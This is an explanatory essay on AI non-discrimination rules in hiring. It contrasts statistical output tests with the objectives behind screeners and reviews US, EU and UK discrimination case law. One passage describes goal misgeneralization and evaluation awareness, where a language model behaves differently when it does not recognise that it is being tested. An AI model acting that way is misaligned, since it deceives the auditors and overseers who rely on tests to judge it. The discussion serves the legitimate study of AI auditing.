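# Non-discrimination rules for AI as tests of outputs rather than objectives

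## Background: output tests and three meanings of "objective"

Non-discrimination rules for artificial intelligence are the laws, regulations and published principles against automated decisions that disadvantage people because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. They cover systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Many of these rules test a system's results by comparing how often each group gets the favourable outcome. Fewer concern what the developers built the system to do, or what it actually does once built.

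Suppose a company receives 4,000 applications for 50 sales jobs and uses software to decide which applicants a recruiter will meet. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. The software does the screening, so an applicant it rejects may never reach a human reviewer.

Such screeners are common, though not universal. In December 2025, SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% worked in HR functions that already used AI, most often for recruiting (27%). Screeners are also being challenged in court. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reported on an applicant who accuses the software company Workday of blocking him from more than 100 jobs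 before any employer considered him. Litigation over Workday's tools is still at an early stage. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) gives March 2027 as the date of the class-action hearing.

### How developers make a screener

The classic recipe starts with a spreadsheet. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, go through it with hiring as their example. Each row is a person whom the company hired in the past. Most columns hold what the company knew when that person applied, and at least one holds how things turned out. For the sales jobs, three invented rows might look like this:

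| Past worker | Years of experience | Degree | Distance from office | Promoted within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | yes | 3 km | yes |
| B | 9 | no | 22 km | no |
| C | 2 | yes | 5 km | yes |

Somebody then has to choose the column to predict, which engineers call the target. The company wants "good" salespeople, but no column records who is good. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that developers must turn a vague wish for good candidates into a question about one measurable property, and that reasonable people will disagree about which. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community, so a force that picks arrests as its target will rank likely arrest-makers highest and gradually employ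 more of them. The sales company picks promotion within three years, perhaps only because its personnel database already records it.

The developers also decide which columns the software may use as predictors. They will normally leave out race and sex, but a permitted variable can still be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected characteristic. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm called Evolv, which found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Evolv dropped the variable because it knew that where people live in the United States is correlated with race, though other companies kept it.

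Next comes training. Write *xᵢ* for the application data of past worker *i*, and *yᵢ* for the target, 1 if the worker got the promotion and 0 if not. The screener is a function *f* with adjustable weights *θ*, and its score for that worker is *f_θ(xᵢ)*. A penalty *ℓ* grows as the score departs from the truth. The training program adjusts *θ* until the average penalty over all *n* workers is as small as it can get:

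average penalty = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Training fits the model to whatever was put in the column *y*, and "good salespeople" does not appear in that line. The training program also sets how much a degree counts, so no programmer decides this by hand. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the program would give handedness no weight if left-handed police officers had done neither better nor worse than right-handed ones.

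The developers then check the screener on past workers whose records they left out of its training. This hold-out check shows whether the screener predicts promotions among people like those in the records. It cannot show whether promotion was a sensible thing to predict, or whether the screener is right about applicants the company turned away, since nobody knows how they would have done.

Once in use, the system gives each new application a score, say 0.71. The company has set a cut-off, say 0.60, that leaves about as many applicants as it has time to interview. Applicants above the cut-off get an interview, and those below it get a rejection email.

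Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs, a "trainer" that turns records into a scoring rule and a "screener" that applies the rule to applicants. Many newer screeners fit this division less neatly. An employer can give a general-purpose language model the job advertisement and a résumé and ask for a rating. The model's developers trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. The employer's request is only an input to the model, and there may be no promotion data at all.

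### Three things called its objective

People could give different answers about the screener's objective without any of them being wrong. The company's head of personnel would say the objective is good salespeople, and the developer would say it is promotion within three years. An analyst who has spent a month with the scores might say that, as far as anyone can tell, the screener picks people who live nearby and write like graduates. The European Union's AI Act leaves room for all of these answers, because its definition of an AI system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* reproduces it, covers systems that generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives".

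The head of personnel has named the deployer's purpose, which is the reason a person or organisation uses a system. An employer's purpose may be to hire good staff or to keep a group out. Barocas and Selbst use the term "masking" for cases where an employer conceals the second purpose by finding an innocuous-seeming variable that is a proxy for race and hiring on that basis. They thought masking was less of a worry than accidental discrimination, because intent is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an elaborate disguise.

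The specified objective is the quantity that developers name and train a system to predict or maximise. It is usually the easiest of the three to find out, because developers had to write it down.

The analyst was looking for the learned objective, meaning what the trained system in fact pursues. For a simple screener, that is just the pattern its scores follow. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similarly modest standard. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the behaviour there can be viewed as performing that task well, and the system need not contain any representation of the goal. The same system can therefore be consistent with several goals at once.

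The objective a program learns can differ from the one specified for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program playing a video game got a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The reward matched the intended goal exactly, but during training, collecting the coin went together with reaching the end of the level, and the program learned to go to the end of the level. The difference became visible only when reaching the end no longer meant collecting the coin.

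In AI safety research, Shah and colleagues draw a related distinction between the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they build in) and the revealed objective (what best describes the resulting behaviour). *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini with part of this distinction, the separation of the specification a designer intends from the one the designer implements. These terms fit non-discrimination rules closely but imperfectly. Safety researchers normally count departures from the designer's wish as failures, but in discrimination law the wish itself may be the offence, and the person who has it is often a customer who designed nothing.

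The deployer's purpose, the specified objective, and the learned objective can each be faulty while the other two are sound, provided each is judged by its own standard. The deployer's purpose should rest on lawful reasons, the specified objective should match an honest purpose, and the learned objective should match the specification.

- *The purpose is faulty.* An employer that wants few women in its warehouse buys a screener that accurately predicts lifting ability, which the job does require, because the employer expects women to score lower.
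- *The specified objective is faulty.* An employer that wants good salespeople gets a screener that accurately predicts past promotions, although the managers who decided those promotions kept passing women over.
- *The learned objective is faulty.* An employer wants good salespeople and the developers train on reliable sales figures, but the scores follow the layout of the résumé, because the best sellers in the records happened to have used the same template.

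The résumé template is invented, but something similar happens. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested several language models on 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became widespread. The models wrote their own versions and then served as evaluators. Most favoured their own versions over the human originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The hiring was simulated and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. No employer asked for this preference, and probably no developer specified it. Xu and colleagues found it because they varied who had written the résumé.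 An audit by race or sex would detect it only if some groups used the favoured model more than others.

Kleinberg and colleagues leave little room for a learned objective of this sort. On their account, the screener is the mechanical result of human choices about target, predictors and training procedure, and it has "no ulterior motives or hidden agenda". This is very useful in practice, because an outsider with the same data can rerun the training and see whether an honest process would have produced the company's screener. For a model with a few dozen columns, this account seems about right. But a mechanical result can still be unforeseen. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the weights, *θ₁* and *θ₂*, can both do well on the training data but differ on other data. Which one training produces depends on the tendencies of the learning method and on chance factors such as the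 random starting values. Nobody at the sales company chose the template over the ability to sell, but the company's records did not distinguish the two.

### Output tests and objective tests

An output test is a requirement that a system passes or fails based on a statistic computed from its outputs, regardless of what produced them. An objective test is a requirement about what a person or system is aiming at, not only the results. For the sales company, an output test might require the share of women who get an interview to be at least four-fifths of the share of men. An objective test might require the developers to disclose the target they trained the screener on and show that this target measures good work in the job.

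The distinction has older roots in the law. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group and lacks adequate justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a rule that stockroom workers must be at least six feet tall.

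New York City law requires the statistical part of an output test. Under the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), employers who use an automated screener must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish the results. In the rule's worked example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) go forward. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.979. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so a pass mark has to come from another source.

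In another of the rule's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor must find the median score, count how many people in each group scored above it, and compare the groups. The auditor doesn't need to know what "culture fit" means or whose judgments the developers used to train the software to do this calculation.

The EU's AI Act also has a requirement about objectives. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, a system's technical documentation must include its intended purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for", which covers the specified objective, at least formally. The documentation must also include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, so one document can hold material for testing both outputs and objectives. The annex does not list the learned objective as such, although its entry on foreseeable unintended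 outcomes comes close.

In what they choose to publish, more vendors have discussed disparities than aims. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic hiring assessments. They counted 15 that mentioned bias or legal compliance, but only five that gave any information on validation, the evidence that a score is related to job performance. The sample is old, and websites don't show everything a company does.

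Output tests can also be more thorough than a comparison of rates. In a paired-résumé audit, a method economists developed to detect discrimination by human employers, the two résumés match on qualifications but differ in the applicant's apparent race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 language models and found that the direction of the bias reversed between earlier and later model generations. A result for one version of a screener is therefore poor evidence about the next, even when the employer's purpose has not changed.

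Now suppose that the sales company's screener passes every check anyone tries. Men and women reach the interview at nearly the same rate, for example, and changing the name on a résumé leaves its score unchanged. A second screener gives each of the test applicants the same score as the first, but uses the résumé template to do so. Because the two screeners' outputs are identical, every statistic computed from them is too. The screeners can differ only outside the tested conditions, meaning the inputs, prompts and settings under which someone examined them. They might differ next spring, for example, when a careers website gives everyone the template. A language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test might depart from its tested behaviour whenever it does not recognise one. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness.

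If a screener's outputs are acceptable in every condition tested, the tests have ruled out every objective that would have produced an unacceptable output in those conditions. It is harder to say which objectives remain, and whether any of them would matter to the people who apply next.

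## What direct and indirect discrimination law examines

A woman whom the sales company's screener rejects could sue for direct or indirect discrimination. Article 1 of the UN's 1965 convention on racial discrimination combines the two ideas by covering distinctions based on race that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. That phrase is a useful but rough summary of discrimination law, because European judges don't examine purpose in the ordinary sense in direct discrimination cases, and both European and American judges examine more than effect in indirect ones.

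### The United States

American courts treat the first theory, disparate treatment, as a matter of intent. The second came out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a US Supreme Court case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Black employees challenged the promotion rules at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 workers were Black. Until 1965 the company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, whose best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it began to require a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. Some existing workers without a diploma could later transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical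 comprehension test. The pass marks were near the median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a case about another employer, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

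The lower courts found no intention to discriminate behind these requirements, and the appeals court treated that finding as decisive. The Supreme Court did not overturn the finding, and it noted in the company's favour that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to high school. It still ruled against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

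Consequences alone did not make an employer liable, however. Burger said that an employer must show that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", and Duke Power could not. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve its workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well and winning promotions. Burger also said that the Act does not require anyone to hire a person for belonging to a minority. Employers could keep testing applicants, as long as the tests "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

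In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The Congressional Research Service sets out how a case now proceeds:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a substantial disparity. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough by itself. Regulators generally look for a selection rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
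3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. For the stockroom with the height rule, that might mean buying step stools.

Only the first step concerns effects. At the second and third, a judge must consider what the employer needs and whether this practice is a sensible way to get it.

*Griggs* interpreted a statute, and the Supreme Court soon declined to apply the same rule under the Constitution, which binds governments rather than private companies. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia police had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that this disproportion alone did not violate the guarantee of equal protection, and that a claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*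 (1979) made purpose harder to prove. Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for civil-service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators almost certainly foresaw that this would disadvantage women, but the Court held that purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. A city government that keeps using a screener it knows rejects more women, while regretting that effect, has therefore not violated the Constitution on that ground alone, though it may well have violated Title VII.

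Lawyers have long disputed the rationale for disparate impact, and the federal government has recently been withdrawing its support for it. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 2025 executive order told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* lists a December 2025 rule in which the Justice Department rescinded some of its own regulations to carry out the order. Neither the order nor the rule stops a rejected applicant from suing a private employer under Title VII.

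### The European Union and the United Kingdom

*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) notes that American disparate impact law influenced its European counterpart, indirect discrimination law. The standard definitions are in Article 2 of two EU directives from 2000. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, and Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Later directives on sex use much the same wording. Both directives from 2000 define direct discrimination by comparing the claimant with someone in a comparable situation. A neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses means that are "appropriate and necessary".

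Direct discrimination in this sense does not require intent to discriminate, as Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated*. It also has almost no defences, so an organisation that has treated someone worse on a forbidden ground usually cannot escape liability by arguing that this was reasonable. A lot therefore depends on what counts as a "ground".

In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a husband and wife, both 61, went to the council's swimming pool. The council let people of pensionable age swim free because they were likely to have less money. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so the wife got in free and the husband paid 75 pence. The council had no wish to disadvantage men, but the House of Lords held by a majority that it had discriminated directly, because the husband would have swum free but for his sex.

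The UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009). JFS, an oversubscribed Jewish school in London, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, either through their mother's descent or Orthodox conversion. It turned down a 13-year-old boy whose Italian mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. Nobody doubted that the motive was religious or accused the school or the Chief Rabbi of racism in the popular sense. Five of the nine judges still found direct discrimination on the ground of ethnic origin. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, two of the other four would also have ruled against the school, but on the basis of indirect discrimination, because it had not shown that its policy was proportionate.

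Lord Phillips explained that "grounds" could mean either the motive for a decision or the factual criteria behind it, and that in discrimination law it means the criteria. Lady Hale distinguished two "why" questions, one about what caused the treatment and one about its motive or purpose, which has no bearing on liability.

Sometimes the criterion is written down, as at the pool and the school, but in other cases a court has to work it out. Lord Phillips imagined a shopkeeper who tells a fat black man, "I do not serve people like you." A judge would need to know whether the man's weight or his colour led to the refusal, but not why the shopkeeper objects to it. Lady Hale added that an employer may sincerely believe it is choosing on merit while in fact choosing by race, which is also direct discrimination.

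A ground is therefore the criterion that led to the treatment, not the motive or the outcome. The council's charge was unlawful because of the criterion that led to it, even though the council's motive was to help people on low incomes. The man who paid 75 pence would have paid the same if the pool had charged everyone who came after noon.

### Whether indirect discrimination is an output test

Indirect discrimination law is partly concerned with outcomes. An organisation's lack of intent is no defence (*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, 2025), and claimants usually prove the disadvantage with statistics.

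Claimants alleging indirect discrimination don't have to explain why a requirement puts their group at a disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) concerned a general skills test that civil servants had to pass before they could apply for certain promotions. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The probability of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%, and nobody knew the reason for them. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to find the reason, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale observed that there is no generally accepted explanation for why women have lower chess grades than men on average, but an employer that required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage. Under this ruling,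 a claimant can show that an opaque AI screener disadvantages a group without showing how the screener works.

The same judgment also decided the case of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain. The Prison Service raised chaplains' pay with length of service, and it had paid Muslim chaplains salaries only since 2002. In April 2011 they earned £31,847 on average, while Christian chaplains earned £33,811. The Court accepted that the pay scale disadvantaged Muslim chaplains, but Mr Naeem lost because an employment tribunal had found the scale a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. That aim was to reward service and experience while the Prison Service made an orderly move to a shorter scale. The appeal tribunal suggested ways to close the gap sooner, such as backdating the Muslim chaplains' service or giving them an extra increment. Lady Hale agreed that tribunals must consider such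 alternatives when a claimant suggests them or they are obvious, but she held that the question was one of fact for the employment tribunal, whose decision stood.

The EU's Court of Justice had long before developed this way of examining employers' reasons. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that the exclusion had to meet a real business need and be appropriate and necessary to meet it. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and under two metres up elsewhere, saying this was to prevent tampering. The Court told the national judges to find out first whether ethnic origin had determined the decision,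 which would make it direct discrimination. If it had not, they were to ask whether less intrusive measures would work as well. Even if none would, they had to weigh the benefit against the harm to the residents, who could not easily read their meters and had to live with the suggestion that they were thieves.

Indirect discrimination law examines the justification for a disparity as well as the disparity itself, so it is not purely a test of outputs. Suppose two sales companies use different screeners, and each passes 20% of men and 12% of women. The first company shows that its scores predict how much people go on to sell, and that no fairer method works as well. The second can only say that its screener seems to find good people. A court could well rule for the first company and against the second, even though their pass rates are identical.

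The table sets out which parts of each doctrine concern reasons and which concern effects.

| Doctrine | What the court examines | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Whether a government acted because of the harm to a group | Reason (purpose) |
| US disparate treatment | Whether the employer intended to treat someone worse for a protected characteristic, or openly classified people by it | Reason (intent or explicit criterion) |
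| EU and UK direct discrimination | Which criterion or fact produced the worse treatment | Reason (ground, not motive) |
| Disparate impact, step 1; indirect discrimination, disadvantage | Whether a practice disadvantages a protected group | Effect |
| Disparate impact, steps 2 and 3; indirect discrimination, justification | What the practice is for, whether it works, and whether something fairer would do | Reason (aim and means) |

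The justification stage is limited as a test of objectives. Courts reach it only after a claimant has shown a disadvantage, so if a screener treats men and women alike on average, the employer may never have to justify using it, however peculiar its objective. Courts also assess the aim that the employer puts forward and can support with evidence, which may not be the aim it privately had. The outcome is hard to predict as well. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a "standard" than a "rule", and adds that a bank's customer cannot see whether the bank's AI system refuses a disproportionate share of women.

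### The screener in court

The sales company's screener predicts promotion and passes 20% of men and 12% of women. A rejected woman therefore has good initial evidence for an indirect discrimination claim, and the company has to justify using the screener. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) examines how such a case would be decided in Europe. Saving money is unlikely to be a sufficient aim on its own, but finding people who will succeed probably is. The harder question is whether the screener is an appropriate means to that aim. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker has argued that an accurate model usually will be, because human recruiters are unlikely to predict as well, and that the employer need not explain the individual factors behind a score.

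Kelly-Lyth replies with the example of a screener much like the sales company's, which gives high scores to people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. People with high scores do go on to get good reviews and quick promotions. But managers write the reviews and decide the promotions, and if they favour men, the model accurately predicts only their preferences. A court could therefore refuse to treat accuracy as proof of appropriateness, and could ask the employer why slow speech helps anyone do the job. Kelly-Lyth concedes that existing case law may support Hacker's reading, though the legislation does not require it. The US case *Griggs* gives her view some support, because the Court wanted evidence about job performance and would not accept a company's general opinion of quality instead. If her view prevails, courts can use the justification stage to examine the specified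 objective.

The law treats the deployer's purpose differently. A warehouse owner who uses a lifting test to keep women out would have a plausible defence to a disparate impact claim, because the job does require lifting. Under Title VII, however, business necessity is no defence if a claimant can prove that the owner intended to discriminate. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) suggests that the law will usually class an employer's unintentional discrimination by proxy as indirect discrimination.

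Most legal writers have assumed that last point. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, still writes that direct discrimination "quickly reaches its limits" with algorithms, because they mostly use neutral-looking data. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, disagree with this consensus and argue that some biased algorithms in common use may discriminate directly, in which case their owners could generally offer no justification.

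Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn the clearest version of the argument into two conditions. The first, proxy capacity, requires the model to contain a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic, such as the link between pregnancy and sex. The second, proxy use, requires that criterion to have had a significant influence on someone's worse result. For example, a face-recognition dataset may contain plenty of information about skin colour without a particular model using it against anyone.

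The link can run through several variables at once. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance is weak evidence of a recent graduate's sex, but a model that rewards attendance in combination with age may be rewarding something that only men can have. An engineer could easily miss this, and Weerts and colleagues show why with a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Sex and position in the household score only 0.271 on a scale where 0 means that two variables are unrelated and 1 means that they are interchangeable. Yet almost everyone labelled "husband" is male and almost everyone labelled "wife" is female, so the low average hides two nearly perfect proxies.

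Weerts and colleagues say that comparing selection rates is not enough to find this kind of discrimination. Suppose 2,000 women and 2,000 men apply to the sales company, and 400 of each get an interview. Suppose also that 100 of the women went to women's colleges, and that the screener marked all of them down for it and none got an interview. The impact ratio is still exactly 1, so it doesn't reveal how these women were treated. Under Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument, they have a strong claim of direct discrimination, just as the man at the swimming pool did, although the council's policy did not harm most men.

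The best objection is that real screeners seldom work like this. A typical one adds up dozens of weak clues, such as distance from the office, vocabulary and gaps between jobs, each of which applies to some men and some women. British courts have required an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies this standard to systems that treat people differently according to how uncertain a model is about them. It concludes that uncertainty is not a close enough proxy, and that indirect discrimination is the more plausible claim. Courts could relax the standard, but if a loose correlation were enough, nearly every case of indirect discrimination would become direct and employers would lose the justification defence.

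This objection limits the argument but does not refute it. The Court of Justice has been more flexible than the British courts. In a case about workplace dress, it held that a ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Adams-Prassl and colleagues also claimed only that some algorithms are directly discriminatory. These would include the women's-college screener, but almost certainly not a screener that relies on distance from the office.

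Campbell and Smith's theory in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2022) might rule out even the first. On their account, someone discriminates directly by regarding a person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating them badly. A formula with no representation of sex does not seem able to regard sex as such a factor, and the company may not know what the formula is doing. But the Eastleigh council did not regard being male as a reason to charge anyone either, so the theory seems to require a different result in *James*, a decision British courts have followed ever since.

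The argument is much harder to make in the United States. Weerts and colleagues explain that disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic. They say most scholars therefore assume that a company can avoid it by leaving race and sex out of the data, as long as it did not choose other variables in order to discriminate. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) finds no clear US legal test for variables that stand in for race.

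None of these doctrines was designed to examine the objective a model has learned. The closest case is Lady Hale's example of an employer who sincerely believes in merit but chooses by race, because there a tribunal looks past the stated policy to what drove the decision. Weerts and colleagues doubt that this approach can be applied to software in its current form, since judges have decided such cases by intuition and left no clear test to apply to a model. Direct and indirect discrimination also both depend on a protected characteristic. If the screener favours a résumé template that men and women of every background use equally often, a good salesperson who is rejected for using a different template has no claim under either.

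## Whether a disparity is evidence of motive or a wrong in itself

If the sales company's screener passes 20% of men and 12% of women, and the company cannot show that the scores have anything to do with selling, a rejected woman has a strong disparate impact claim in the United States. Lawyers disagree about why. Some see a pointless requirement that rejects women at a higher rate as evidence that the company wanted to keep them out, while others think nobody should lose a job to such a requirement, whatever the company wanted. This disagreement can decide who wins a case, and the US Justice Department took a side in June 2026.

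### Two readings of disparate impact

Primus (2003), in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, distinguished the two positions while examining whether statutes that forbid disparate impact are constitutional. *Washington v. Davis* had held that the Constitution does not itself forbid disparate impact, and lawyers had since assumed that Congress could forbid it by statute. But the Supreme Court had become hostile to government action that allocates opportunities among racial groups, even to make up for past discrimination, and a statute that determines liability partly by counting results by race looks somewhat similar. Primus concluded that such statutes were constitutional, but that some accounts of their purpose were easier to defend than others.

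On the evidentiary reading, disparate impact law is a way to find hidden motives, since employers who want to exclude a group seldom admit it. Suppose a warehouse owner requires packers to have a degree, which excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, and refuses to switch to a packing test that costs no more and picks better packers. It is hard to see why the owner would refuse unless they liked the result. This reading also avoids the constitutional puzzle because, as Primus notes, nobody has ever thought a ban on intentional discrimination unconstitutional.

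The view that a disparity matters only as evidence of intent doesn't describe what courts have done. In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. On this view, that finding should have ended the case, but the company still lost. It is also unclear what kind of intent the disparity should be evidence of. Huq (2017), in *Judging Discriminatory Intent*, points out that the Supreme Court has never given a single definition and uses several competing ones. Primus sympathised with anyone who wanted to save disparate impact doctrine by describing it this way, but he thought the harm might outweigh the benefit, because people would learn to see racial inequality mainly as the work of bad actors in the present, when much of it is inherited.

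On the substantive reading, an unjustified barrier is wrong even if nobody meant any harm. The workers Duke Power kept out of its better departments lost just as much if the managers were only careless. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), applies the same idea to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows writes that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, so an employer's good intentions are not enough to justify it.

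But a pointless barrier is unfair to everyone it stops, and disparate impact law helps only when the barrier falls more heavily on a protected group. The substantive reading therefore needs a further reason for singling out these groups. Primus draws that reason from history. Black workers in North Carolina were less likely to have diplomas after decades of segregated schooling, so a needless diploma rule extended that disadvantage from school to employment.

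The objection that has troubled judges most is that disparate impact law can push employers into disparate treatment. The Supreme Court faced it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam on which white candidates as a group did better than Black candidates. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city discarded the results and promoted nobody. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment and won. The Court held that an employer may not take such a step because of race without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that New Haven had no such basis.

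The majority left the constitutional question open. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring, thought this only postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to decide it. In his view, disparate impact law makes employers examine the racial results of their policies and change the policies because of those results, which is itself racial discrimination. He considered whether the law could be defended as an evidentiary tool that helps to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but doubted that Title VII could be described this way, since it has no defence for an employer who acted in good faith.

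Scalia's objection is strongest against an employer who gives up a useful test to improve its numbers. It is weaker against one who drops a requirement that never served a purpose, because nobody has much of a claim to benefit from a pointless rule. *Ricci* may also depend on its facts. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the firefighters had studied for months and that the city changed its mind only after they had sat the exam.

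In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that claimants can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and it drew on both readings. It reasoned partly that such claims help to uncover disguised prejudice, which is the evidentiary reading. Like *Griggs*, it also spoke of removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", which fits the other reading. The Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, because defendants might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. Claimants must therefore trace the disparity to a particular policy, and defendants must be allowed to explain what the policy is for.

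The readings differ on how good that explanation has to be. Suppose the sales company rejects everyone without a degree because its managers sincerely believe that graduates sell more, though nobody has checked. This belief is a reasonably good defence on the evidentiary reading, since it is an innocent explanation for the rule, but a poor one on the substantive reading, because the managers may be wrong and would then have rejected people for no good reason.

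### Inferring bias from success rates

Economists have long studied a statistical version of the evidentiary reading. A simple comparison of how often lenders approve white and minority applicants is hard to interpret, because the groups may differ in ways that would matter to an unbiased lender. Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision instead. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the lender has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard, approving only the exceptionally safe ones. The same reasoning works in reverse for police searches. If searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers do, officers are probably searching minority drivers on weaker suspicion.

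Economists call this the outcome test. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains that it is attractive because an analyst need not know why an officer made any particular search. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) still counts it among the most popular methods. Despite its name, analysts use the test to learn about the decision-maker's aims from results alone.

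It can fail badly. Suppose a recruiter at the sales company knows exactly how likely each applicant is to do well in the job. Of 200 men, 100 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 20% chance. Of 200 women, 50 have a 90% chance, 50 have a 60% chance and 100 have a 20% chance. A fair recruiter hires everyone whose chance is at least 50%. A biased recruiter uses the same threshold for men but requires at least 80% for women.

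| Recruiter | Men hired | Men who do well | Women hired | Women who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (50% for everyone) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Biased (50% for men, 80% for women) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |

Under the fair recruiter, the men do better than the women, so the outcome test suggests that the men had to meet a higher standard. Under the biased recruiter, the success rates are equal and the test detects no bias, although 50 women with a better-than-even chance lost the job because of their sex.

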